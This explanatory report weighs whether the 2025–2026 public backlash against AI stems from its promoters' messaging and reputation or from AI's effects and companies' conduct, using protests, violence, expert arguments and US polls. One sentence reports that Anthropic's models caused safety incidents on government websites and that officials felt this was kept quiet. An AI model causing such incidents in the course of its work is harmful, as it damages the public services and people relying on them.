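# Is the Public Backlash Against AI Mainly a Reputational Problem Caused by Its Promoters?

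## What the backlash against AI consists of

The backlash against artificial intelligence (AI) includes both negative public opinion and actions such as protests, lawsuits, boycotts and votes. It is aimed mainly at generative AI, software that produces text, pictures or music on request. Most people first encountered this software through ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in late 2022. Opposition grew through 2025 and became hard to ignore in 2026. Public opinion worsened in polls, and young people in particular grew angrier. Graduates booed speakers who praised AI, and shoppers and readers rejected AI-made products and writing. Towns fought data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, while writers, artists and the families of chatbot users filed lawsuits. A very few people made threats or used violence. Most of the evidence comes from the United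 States.

### The graduation speeches

The most public display of the backlash came at American graduation ceremonies in May 2026. On 8 May Gloria Caulfield, a property executive, told graduates of the University of Central Florida that AI was "the next industrial revolution", and the crowd began booing almost at once. *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026) describes her turning to the people behind her to ask what had happened. The crowd cheered when she then said that AI had played no part in anyone's life a few years earlier. The next day, according to Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026), the record executive Scott Borchetta responded to boos at Middle Tennessee State University with "Deal with it". Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, was booed on 15 May while addressing about 10,000 graduates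 at the University of Arizona.

Schmidt called the fear "rational", according to Fox Business' *Eric Schmidt met with boos during University of Arizona commencement speech*, and urged the graduates to shape the technology rather than reject it. Olivia Malone, a graduate on her way to law school, told Hollingsworth and Gecker that the speech felt like "the longest Gemini ad ever" (Gemini is Google's AI model). She also pointed out that the university discourages students from using AI and penalises those who do. At Marquette University in Milwaukee, students petitioned against Chris Duffey, an AI "evangelist" at the software company Adobe, and booed him when he spoke anyway. One of them, Sami Wargo, had applied for around 30 jobs and landed none. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 was at its highest in a dozen years. The grievance at Glendale Community College in Arizona was more concrete.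 An AI system for reading out names skipped several students, and the audience booed the college president when she blamed the system.

The booing of Schmidt in Arizona may not have been only about AI, because some of the crowd had other objections to him. Student groups had objected to him over a former partner's allegations of sexual assault, which he denies, and people near Malone were shouting about the appearance of Schmidt's name in the Jeffrey Epstein files, which does not in itself imply wrongdoing. Praise of AI also did not always provoke a protest. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, told graduates of Carnegie Mellon University that AI would change every industry, and Axios' *The new college graduation ritual* (2026) records no audible pushback. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, was cheered at Grand Valley State University, but according to Manila Bulletin's *Of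 graduation ceremonies and AI* (2026), his speech did not praise AI.

Avoiding the subject of AI did not prevent protest either. In June, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, avoided it in his speech at Stanford, and students walked out over Project Nimbus, Google's cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government (Stanciuc 2026, *Google's Sundar Pichai chose optimism over AI at Stanford*). They were protesting against the company's conduct, so no rewriting of the speech would have met their complaint.

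### Refusal, local resistance and campaigning

Refusing to buy a product, or making a publisher withdraw one, has more commercial effect than booing. AI-made goods have flooded online marketplaces, but Rogelberg (2026), in *'Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets'*, found shoppers choosing human work instead. Music listeners are more divided. In a survey by the data firm Luminate, reported in Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), more people felt uncomfortable than comfortable with AI in music, but about a third did not care either way. Interest fell between May and November because people who had started out positive changed their minds.

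In publishing, readers suspected AI use in *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, and complained about its prose for months. Hachette had released the book in Britain and planned to publish it in the United States. Publishers Weekly's *While AI discourse rages, publishing has more questions than answers* (2026) reports that Hachette dropped it in March 2026, shortly after The New York Times approached the company with evidence of AI use. Ballard denied having used AI and blamed an acquaintance who had edited the book, according to Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026). The case shows how much harm suspicion alone can do to a book, though some readers objected because they found the novel shallow, regardless of whether AI wrote it.

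Resistance to data centres is mostly local, and it includes people who may have no opinion about chatbots. They come to council meetings to talk about electricity, water and land. Some of these meetings have become hostile. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes police arresting residents and officials receiving threats.

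A smaller group campaigns against AI itself. Its best-known organisations are PauseAI and Stop AI, and Stop AI's members have engaged in civil disobedience. One of Stop AI's founders, Reichstadter, staged a hunger strike outside the headquarters of the AI company Anthropic. He was later jailed for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. A member of Stop AI's legal defence team served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was on stage in a San Francisco theatre, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

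### Threats and violence

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, a man arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and, according to the criminal complaint, told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and found on him a document about "our impending extinction" that threatened Altman (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*). He faces federal charges over the device and the damage, as well as charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, and has pleaded not guilty.

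Four days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers" under the doormat. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its headquarters after a person once associated with Stop AI spoke of wanting to harm its employees. Common Dreams recalled that episode in its coverage of the firebombing. In *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a Wall Street Journal article, Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) examined records of several threats against staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, including an alleged threat to skin employees' children.

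Some incidents usually listed as anti-AI violence do not belong on the list. Two days after the firebombing, a gun went off near Altman's home, and police booked two people for negligent discharge of a firearm (The Next Web, 2026). That charge implies carelessness and is not evidence of hostility to AI. On 15 April a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed", but by his own account he had come to give a warning, and police made no arrest. Researchers cannot yet say how fast such violence is growing, because nobody has compiled a comprehensive database of attacks on technology and its representatives. Lubrano (2026) acknowledges this in *A Silent Escalation*, although he believes that such violence has quietly escalated in recent years and that the number of people and groups with extreme anti-technology views has been growing for about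 fifteen years.

Some people in Silicon Valley accused critics of AI of having inspired the firebombing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). One commentator told CNN (2026) that it was wrong to "lump all AI critics together as 'doomers'", the nickname for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack. PauseAI added that Moreno-Gama had held no role in the group, though he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages there, none with an explicit call to violence.

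Scholars of extremism side with the critics here. Lubrano, who teaches at the University of Bath, observes that most opposition to data centres has been peaceful and concerns their social and environmental costs. He thinks treating it as a security threat would help extremists recruit. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, likewise rejects treating scepticism about AI as a marker of extremism. A handful of suspects also cannot explain the opinions of millions. The suspect whose motives are best documented wrote about human extinction, while the graduates who booed were mostly worried about finding work.

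### Who the promoters are

The promoters of AI are the companies that build and sell it, their executives and investors, and the groups they fund to speak for it. The most prominent companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The public hears mainly from a few chief executives, especially Altman. Lozano and Oyekanmi call him a "preeminent voice" on both the promise and the dangers of the technology. After the attack on his home, he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified". The industry's message is hard to summarise partly because one of its main promoters also says that fear of AI is justified.

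Many people praise AI without being promoters in this sense. Caulfield works for a property developer and Borchetta runs a record label, but their audiences booed them much as Arizona's booed Schmidt. Two speeches are limited evidence, but they suggest that audiences don't only boo speakers from AI companies. People also hear about AI from employers. The social media company Snap, for example, linked its plan to cut about 1,000 jobs to its growing use of AI. Maitraye Das, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who studies young people's use of AI, says that students hear a "corporate mouthpiece narrative" from technology executives just when they fear not finding a job.

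*Beyond Misuse* offers one explanation of why so much anger is directed at so few targets. When an AI system contributes to a harm, such as a lost job or a refused benefit, often no single person decided that it should happen, which the article calls the "accountability gap". People who cannot find the person responsible may turn on more visible targets, such as chief executives, data centres and the councillors who approve them. The argument is theoretical, and the article does not test it against a representative set of cases.

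### Disliking, worrying, regulating, refusing

The phrase "opposition to AI" often covers four different things: a feeling of dislike, an expectation that AI will do harm, an opinion that governments should regulate it, and a refusal to use it. These often occur together, but someone who enjoys using a chatbot can still want it regulated.

Some students who worry about AI use it anyway. In a study by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, 57% of American college students said they used AI in their coursework every week, and 20% every day. In *College students are booing commencement speakers celebrating AI*, Rogelberg (2026) compared these figures with the booing. The comparison alone proves little, since the students who boo and the students who use AI could be different people. Das, however, found students who believed that doing homework with AI would stunt their own critical thinking but did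 it anyway, because their classmates were using it and abstaining seemed worse to them.

Axios took young people's growing use of AI as a sign that they find it useful. Das's students did find it useful, in a way, but they also felt they had little choice about using it. Rising use therefore does not refute polls in which people say they dislike or fear AI, and those polls do not predict that people will stop using it.

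### How polls and experiments work

A poll estimates what a large population thinks by questioning a small part of it. The pollster picks people at random, or adjusts the results so that the mix of ages, education and so on matches the population's. Even a random sample will differ a little from the population by chance, and the margin of error measures how much. For a simple random sample of *n* people who split about evenly on a question, the margin is roughly 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or 3 percentage points for 1,000 people. If half of such a sample say they are worried, the pollster reports a range of 47% to 53%, and ranges calculated this way contain the true figure about 95 times in 100.

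Margins of error are larger for smaller groups and for comparisons between groups. In an Axios Harris poll of May 2026, 42% of Generation Z (roughly, people in their teens and twenties) expected AI to harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, against 39% of Generation X and 33% of millennials. If 500 people from each generation had answered, the margin of error on the difference between any two generations would be about 6 points. Generation Z's 9-point gap with millennials would then probably be real, but its 3-point gap with Generation X could easily be due to chance.

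A poll's margin of error accounts only for chance in who gets sampled. It doesn't account for people who refuse to take part or for the wording of the question. A company might tell residents that a planned data centre will take 2% of the county's water, or that it will leave 98% for everyone else. If the two versions produce different levels of support, the difference is a framing effect, which is a change in opinion caused by wording or emphasis when the facts given are the same. A source effect is a change caused by who delivers a message when its content is the same. A researcher could test for one by showing people the same paragraph about AI and jobs, signed by Altman in some copies and by a university economist in others.

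Researchers measure such effects with a survey experiment. They divide respondents into groups at random, give each group a different text or question, and compare the answers. Because the division is random, only chance makes the groups differ in age, politics, temperament or anything else that might affect their answers, so any difference larger than chance would produce must come from the text or question. Studies of art use the same method. AIhub's *A backlash against AI imagery in ads may have begun* (2025) reports that when researchers randomly label the same paintings as the work of a human or of an AI, people judge the ones labelled human more beautiful, meaningful and profound. Since the paintings are the same, the label must account for the difference. But participants in these studies see a label, and people outside the laboratory may not.

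Students at Arizona booed Schmidt and students at Carnegie Mellon heard Huang out, but the two men differed in their words and reputations as well as their audiences. Any of these differences could account for the result. A proper test would present the same speech to many randomly assigned audiences. Survey experiments come close to that, but they usually record people's answers minutes after they read a paragraph, which may not match what they think a month later or when a data centre is being built behind their house.

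Several industry leaders blame the backlash on bad marketing, frightening predictions or hostile campaigners, while their critics say people object to what AI and its makers do. If the problem is presentation, better publicity can fix it, and the companies can keep building and selling much as they do now. Otherwise, publicity will leave most of the opposition in place, and the products, the companies' conduct or the law will have to change.

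## The rival explanations and what would decide between them

People who blame the backlash on presentation disagree about what went wrong, and each claim implies a different remedy. If executives have been too gloomy, they can speak more optimistically, but that won't help much if the public dislikes the executives themselves.

### Benefits that nobody advertised

In November 2026, after the American elections had exposed growing hostility to AI, Eric Schmidt, whom graduates in Arizona had booed in May, complained that the companies talk about the negatives without the positives, and that people dwell more on the negatives (TechRadar, *‘Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits’*). Sam Altman had wished for "better marketing" in April, while discussing OpenAI's purchase of the talk show TBPN (TheWrap, *Sam Altman Calls TBPN Hosts ‘Genius Marketers,’ Vows Editorial Independence*).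 In August he said that the industry had explained AI's benefits poorly (Washington Examiner, *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’*, 2026). Paul Argenti, an expert on corporate reputation at Dartmouth College, predicts that the first company to understand how to shape its message "is going to win" (Axios, *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*).

There is a reasonable argument for publicising AI's benefits. Many of them are small and scattered, such as a few minutes saved on a letter, and the people who enjoy them may hardly notice, while a data centre is harder to miss. If people are overlooking real benefits, pointing them out corrects a mistake and deceives nobody. This argument relies on what scholars call the deficit model, the assumption that people oppose a technology because they lack information about it. But millions of people have used ChatGPT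 and Gemini, as TechRadar points out, and they can appreciate the benefits and still be unhappy. Altman doesn't blame all the resistance on poor explanation either. In the August interview he called some scepticism about rapid change "probably a good feature of human society".

### Fear as a sales pitch

In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, written soon after Schmidt's speech in Arizona, the economist Paul Krugman argues that people fear AI partly because the companies selling it told them to. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs. Krugman believes the executives wanted to attract investors, who would pay for a technology that was about to transform the economy, and businesses, which would hurry to buy it for fear of being left behind. He thinks the executives realised only later that they had alarmed everyone else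 as well. Altman has made a similar charge against Amodei, whose warnings he called "fear-based marketing", although Krugman blames Altman too.

Krugman infers this motive from who stood to gain and cites no document or witness. The executives may have believed what they said. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, observes that both Amodei and Altman have since softened their forecasts while their companies prepare to sell shares to the public. That fits a financial motive, but they would also have softened their forecasts if the evidence had changed their minds. The motive matters less for explaining the backlash than it might seem, since a sincere warning can frighten people as much as a cynical one.

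Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, also faults Amodei's talk of danger, but her explanation doesn't involve investors. She argues that a company that keeps promising safety keeps reminding people of danger. She draws on research by the historian Richard Popp, who found that airlines in the 1930s had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements, because any of them might make a reader think of a crash. Pan Am broke with this tradition by advertising its security in the 1980s, when hijackers and bombers were threatening transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people.

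The Pan Am story is weaker support than the 1930s rules. A bomb that kills 270 people will damage an airline's standing whatever its advertisements said, so the case can't separate the effect of the campaign from that of the attack. The airlines' silence shows only what advertisers believed about passengers, and that belief may have been wrong.

Geoffrey Hinton's warning is further evidence against the idea that frightening talk is enough to turn the public against AI. Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and began warning that AI might threaten humanity. According to Fortune (2026), there was "no meaningful public backlash" at the time for his warning to join. ChatGPT was a few months old and still astonished people, and data centres were not yet a political issue. His warning did not produce a backlash by itself, but it could have contributed to a later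 one. People may also respond differently to hearing about their jobs for three years than to hearing about extinction once.

### Outsiders who spread fear

In January 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia complained on a podcast about "very well-respected people" who had spread a "doomer narrative". He said 90% of messages about AI were pessimistic, according to TechSpot, and gave no source for the figure. He thinks that fear discourages the investment that would make AI safer. He also thinks that young people who believe software engineering is finished will not train for it, leaving the country short of engineers.

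Huang mostly blames his peers for frightening the public, though people often quote him as if he were blaming outsiders. Tom's Guide's *'People have painted a doomer narrative'* quotes his podcast remarks about "PhDs and CEOs" who describe dystopian futures to governments. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) describes a May interview in which he said more plainly that the frightening predictions came from "people who are like me, CEOs". Huang therefore agrees with Krugman about who frightened the public. He also sells the chips AI runs on, so he has an obvious interest in calmer customers and lighter regulation.

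In November 2025, David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed outsiders for public distrust of AI, arguing that it was not organic. Fortune (2025) describes his theory of a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", paid for by billionaires from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded research on AI risk. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has also blamed "doomers", along with social-media anger and negative coverage, according to Raw Story's *Industry giants panicking as opposition to AI intensifies with unprecedented speed*.

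To prove Sacks right, it would be necessary to show that opponents of AI got their reasons from such groups, not only that the groups have money. The groups he names are best known for warning about catastrophe, which was not the main complaint of the graduates who booed or of the residents at council meetings.

Industry groups have also accused China of stirring up opposition to data centres. They say they have tracked large numbers of automated posts, although Steve DelBianco, who heads the trade association NetChoice, conceded in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) that Americans have AI anxiety "for a variety of reasons". At least one covert campaign was real. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write posts for it opposing American data centres. But OpenAI "found no evidence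 of meaningful breakout", as quoted in *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, and described the campaign as an attempt to amplify existing concerns. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) calls the evidence for a wider coordinated campaign "thin". OpenAI would benefit from a foreign explanation for local resistance, which makes its finding that these posts had little audience somewhat more credible.

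### Dislike of the people in charge

Perhaps what is said about AI matters less than who says it. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, finds it hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans" than the AI industry. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, says that nobody can trust billionaires to keep people safe. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), which collected these remarks, found that even officials who favour AI wished its leaders would keep quiet and build their products safely. If this view is right, the same technology would have met less opposition if it had come from people the public liked better.

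Politicians' remarks are indirect evidence of public opinion, since they show what politicians think will please voters. They also mix personal dislike with other complaints. Some officials were angry with Anthropic because Amodei had attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning that the company's models had caused safety incidents on government websites. "They were hiding the ball", one of them told Curi. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies after completing its reviews. Whoever is right, the complaint is about the company's conduct, and it would apply equally to a more charming chief executive who had kept quiet.

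### Experience and earned mistrust

In April 2026, Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology site The Verge, published *The People Do Not Yearn for Automation* in response to Altman's wish for better marketing. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users, and almost everyone has seen Google's AI summaries or the low-quality AI content known as slop. Patel argues that people therefore judge AI firsthand, and that "you can't advertise people out of reacting to their own experiences".

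Patel blames the industry's puzzlement on "software brain", his term for the habit of seeing the world as a set of databases that one can control with code. People with this habit see an opportunity in any repeated task, but most people don't. Apple, Google and Amazon have spent more than a decade trying to interest the public in home automation, with little success. AI requires more of people, because it works best when they hand over their email, files and calendars, and Patel thinks they resent having to fit themselves to a machine. After the November elections, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026), he said that AI's costs were too high and its benefits "not real". He added that the industry would stay in trouble until its products improved people's lives so plainly that it needed no advertising campaign.

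Patel's argument works best for people whose complaint is about a product they have used. Much of the opposition concerns things that haven't happened yet, such as losing a job or living next to a planned data centre. People have no experience of these, so they depend on what others tell them. Presentation can also affect experience itself, as in the studies where people thought less of a painting when it was labelled as AI-made. And 900 million weekly users count against the claim that the benefits are not real, even if some of them have employers or classmates who leave them little choice.

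J.B. Branch, who works on AI policy at the consumer group Public Citizen, puts more weight on the companies' record. In a July 2026 opinion article, Branch argues that technology companies have earned the public's mistrust by spending two decades building social networks that spread misinformation and harmed children. He says they then trained AI on books, journalism and music without permission, and laid off workers while warning of more layoffs to come. Executives have an "accountability and responsibility problem", he writes, and mistake it for a public relations problem.

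One difficulty is that Branch treats the industry as a single actor. OpenAI and Anthropic did not run social networks for two decades, so anyone who distrusts them because of Facebook is reacting to the industry's reputation. That may well be sensible, since newcomers with similar incentives may behave similarly. But OpenAI would have faced this kind of distrust even if it had behaved perfectly.

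Neither Branch nor Krugman supports the reputational explanation, although both blame the promoters. Only the first of Krugman's five reasons is about what executives said. The others are the way employers and Google push AI on people who didn't ask for it, the costs of data centres, the trust that technology companies had already lost by 2022, and the link between AI and a few very rich men. He thinks people are right to feel that they have little choice about using AI and right to expect it to concentrate wealth, which are problems that better advertising wouldn't fix.

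Dario Amodei, a leading promoter of AI, agrees that publicity won't work. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker accused him of turning the public against AI and asked him to present a more positive image (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Amodei replied that the problem was "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He argued that ordinary people have distrusted companies and governments for decades and would dismiss an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer", he wrote, adding that the industry had not yet delivered on its big promises. This answer conveniently clears his own warnings of blame, though it is also an unflattering admission for the head of an AI company. But decades-old distrust can't by itself explain opposition that grew in 2025 and 2026, so something else must have changed.

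### Message, messenger, conduct and effects

These arguments involve four possible causes:

- **Message:** what promoters and others say about AI, and how they say it.
- **Messenger:** who says it, and how much people like or trust them.
- **Conduct:** what promoters do, such as using books without permission or concealing an accident.
- **Effects:** what the technology does or is likely to do, whoever owns it and whatever they say.

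The reputational explanation attributes the backlash to what AI's promoters say and who they are, while the substantive explanation attributes it to AI's effects. Companies' conduct doesn't fit entirely under either, because advertising can't undo a broken promise, but the company could have kept the promise and sold the same technology.

People can oppose the same project for different reasons. In Box Elder County, Utah, five residents have joined a lawsuit over Stratos, a planned project, claiming that nobody consulted them adequately. Their complaint is about conduct, and proper consultation might have prevented it. Other neighbours could, hypothetically, have different reasons. One might object to the noise and water use however many meetings the developer held, which would be an objection to the project's effects. Another might have been frightened by a misleading leaflet, and a third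 might accept the same buildings from a local firm but not from a Silicon Valley billionaire.

In practice the causes overlap. Frightening the public to raise money is both messaging and conduct. People may dislike a messenger for his manner or for what they know his company did last year. Experiments on source effects can therefore easily overstate how much a change of spokesman would achieve. If Altman's name makes a paragraph less persuasive, some readers may be reacting to him and others to OpenAI's conduct.

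### What "mainly" means

Everyone in this dispute can find some opponents of AI who fit their explanation, so the argument is really about how many there are. Let *O* be the share of people who oppose AI now. Let *O\** be the share who would oppose it if only the message and the messenger had been different, while the products, the layoffs, the data centres and the companies' conduct had stayed the same. The reputational part of the backlash is then:

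(*O* − *O\**) / *O*

The backlash is mainly reputational if better presentation by better-liked people would have prevented more than half of the opposition.

In a hypothetical country of 1,000 adults, 500 oppose AI, but only 380 would oppose it if it were presented better. The reputational part of the backlash is therefore (500 − 380) / 500, or 24%. Presentation matters, but the backlash is not mainly reputational, because better presentation would have to reduce opposition to below 250 for that to be true.

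Showing that the backlash is not mainly reputational does not show that it is mainly about anything else. Suppose that, of the 380 opponents (76%) whom better presentation alone would not win over, 230 object only to AI's effects or the companies' conduct. The other 150 also object to the presentation, and either objection would be enough to keep them opposed. Better presentation alone would then win over 120 people, while better products and conduct alone would win over 230, or 46% of the opponents. Neither change would win over half, because the 150 would drop their opposition only if the companies made both.

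True warnings complicate the calculation. Suppose that 70 of the 120 people whom better presentation would win over turned against AI because executives warned them about their jobs. If the warnings were baseless, presentation caused this opposition, but if they were sound, the 70 learned something about the technology that they would otherwise have found out later. A fair comparison therefore has to assume that the imaginary, better spokesmen would be honest, including about serious risks. If the warnings were sound, the 70 would still be opposed under such spokesmen, so *O\** would rise from 380 to 450. The reputational part would then shrink from 24% to 10%, and the part due to effects and conduct would grow from 46% to 60%. The verdict for the whole country would therefore depend on whether the executives' forecast about jobs was well founded.

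Some of these forecasts are about years that haven't arrived, so for now the best anyone can do is calculate the figure both ways. Fewer warnings also would not necessarily mean less opposition. Amodei claims that, for public trust, honesty about risks is "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring them. If he is right, an optimistic industry that said nothing about danger might have had more opponents than the real one.

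The answer also depends on what counts as opposition. Someone may dislike AI because of Altman and object to a data centre because of the noise. Reputation could then explain much of the dislike of AI but little of the local resistance, and a single percentage for how much of "the backlash" is reputational would describe neither well.

### What each cause predicts

Nobody can rerun the last few years with different spokesmen, so we have to infer *O\** from indirect evidence. That evidence would look somewhat different depending on which cause was the main one.

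| Evidence | Message | Messenger | Conduct | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends | Opposition rises after alarming statements and falls when the tone softens | Opposition follows the popularity of executives and their companies | Opposition rises after scandals, broken promises and secrecy | Opposition rises as people meet AI and its costs, whatever anyone says |
| Countries | Most opposition where people hear the most warnings | Most opposition where people most dislike technology executives | Less opposition where companies behave better or the law restrains them | Most opposition where AI does or threatens the most harm |
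| Trust | People who trust the companies take their warnings more seriously and fear AI more | Distrust goes with opposition, even among people who expect the same effects | Distrust goes with opposition, and people can name the acts behind it | Expected harm goes with opposition, even among people who trust the companies |
| Experiments | New wording changes many answers | A new name on the same text changes many answers | News of good or bad behaviour changes many answers | News of benefits or harms changes answers; wording and names do little |
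| Facts | Many complaints prove false or exaggerated | People condemn in AI companies what they accept from others | Complaints about the companies' behaviour prove accurate | Complaints about harm prove accurate, even where companies behaved well |
| Campaigns | Good advertising reduces opposition for years | Better-liked spokesmen reduce it | Only changed behaviour reduces it | Only better products or less harm reduce it |

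Trends are the easiest evidence to misread. Alarming forecasts, layoffs and data centres all multiplied in the same few years, so rising opposition fits almost every explanation. Trends are more useful when the possible causes move in different directions. For example, Amodei and Altman have softened their talk about jobs. If the promoters' message were the main cause of the backlash, opposition should have eased afterwards, allowing for some delay.

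The prediction about trust in the "Message" column follows because a warning works only on people who believe it. If Amodei's forecasts frightened people, those who trust him should have been more frightened than those who think he is selling something. Krugman's first reason is therefore in tension with the idea that people distrust the whole industry, at least for the same person at the same time.

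Experiments avoid the problem of several causes changing at once. But reading one paragraph is very different from seeing years of headlines, so an experiment may understate a message's effect as easily as it may mistake a passing effect for a lasting one.

Checking the facts behind a complaint shows whether people are right, but not why they are angry. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes fights over data centres as a proxy for wider anxiety about jobs and daily life. Platformer (2026) traces much of the resistance to a "reasonable fear" of losing work, though it calls the data on job losses mixed. If they are right, a company could prove that its data centre will use hardly any water and still persuade almost nobody, because water was not the main worry. The company might then conclude that its opponents were irrational, even though it had not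 addressed their main concern.

Publicity campaigns come closest to testing the remedy that Schmidt and Altman propose. But a campaign may fail just because it was badly done, and a company that improves its advertising often makes concessions at the same time. If opposition then falls, the concessions may be the reason rather than the advertising.

### Which way trust works

Surveys can show that people who distrust AI companies also tend to oppose AI, but the opposition may have come first. An illustrator might have no particular opinion of OpenAI until her clients start using image generators. She might then lose work, turn against AI, and only afterwards come to distrust the companies that sell it. A pollster who reached her after that would record both attitudes, just as if the distrust had caused the opposition. A general suspicion of powerful institutions could also produce both attitudes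 without either causing the other.

A single survey can't separate these possibilities, however large its sample, but surveying the same people repeatedly would help. If distrust comes first, then among people who don't yet oppose AI, those who distrust the companies in spring should be more likely to oppose it by autumn. Even that result would not prove that the problem is one of image. Researchers would also need to find out why people distrust the companies, because a better spokesman would not have won over someone who distrusts OpenAI for something it did.

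## How opinion has changed over time and differs between countries

American opinion of AI worsened sharply between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. It then held steady in one leading poll and improved in another, before worsening again between 2025 and 2026, especially among young adults. People in many other countries use the same products but worry about them much less.

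### The American polls

Every year since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, has asked people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were mainly concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The latest figure, again 52%, comes from a survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026, published that August in McClain and Park (2026), *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The 2021 question opened with a short explanation of what AI programs do, which later versions dropped, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). That change probably made little difference, since the 2022 result was almost identical.

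Gallup and Bentley University ask adults whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. In May 2023, 40% of 5,458 adults said it does more harm than good (Bentley-Gallup, 2023). A year later, 31% of 5,835 adults said so (Gallup, *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*). The share was 31% again in 2025 and then rose to 39% (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Only 9% now think AI does more good than harm.

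Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults, found that in March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in "day-to-day" life, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting more good fell by only 4 points, to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell by 7. Much of the rise may have come from undecided people making up their minds.

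| Negative answers (%) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park: more concerned than excited, all adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Same question, ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Same question, ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Gallup: more harm than good, all adults | – | – | 40 | 31 | 31 | 39 |
| Same question, ages 18–29 | – | – | 30 | 27 | 36 | 47 |
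| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good in daily life | – | – | – | – | 44 | 55 |

The totals depend heavily on which answers people can choose. In January 2026, 26% of Americans expected AI to have very or somewhat positive effects on society, according to YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026). In March, YouGov (2026) instead offered "entirely" and "mostly" positive, along with an option for equally positive and negative effects, and only 16% gave a positive answer. Opinion had probably not fallen that much in two months. An October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos left almost no room for a middle answer, and 57% called AI bad for society while 42% called it good (Political Wire, *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*, 2026).

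NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters to rate their feelings towards a list of people, groups and terms. Fortune (2026) reports that 26% rated AI positively and 46% negatively, and that only the Democratic Party and Iran did worse.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with different wordings and found that negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes an exception, a survey by the polling company Morning Consult in which 37% of Americans felt positively about AI in May 2026 and 37% felt negatively. Nine months earlier, 44% had felt positively and 27% negatively, so opinion had worsened in that survey too.

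Few of these people seem to want AI abolished. In October 2026, 64% of Americans polled by The Associated Press and the research centre NORC said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Pew had found 63% in February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes the public as wanting to slow AI development but not stop it.

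### Warnings, events and the calendar

If frightening talk by executives caused the backlash, opinion should have worsened afterward. Pew's largest jump in concern did come during a period of many warnings. In March 2023, Elon Musk and thousands of others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Hinton left Google in May. At the end of that month, Altman, Amodei and hundreds of scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

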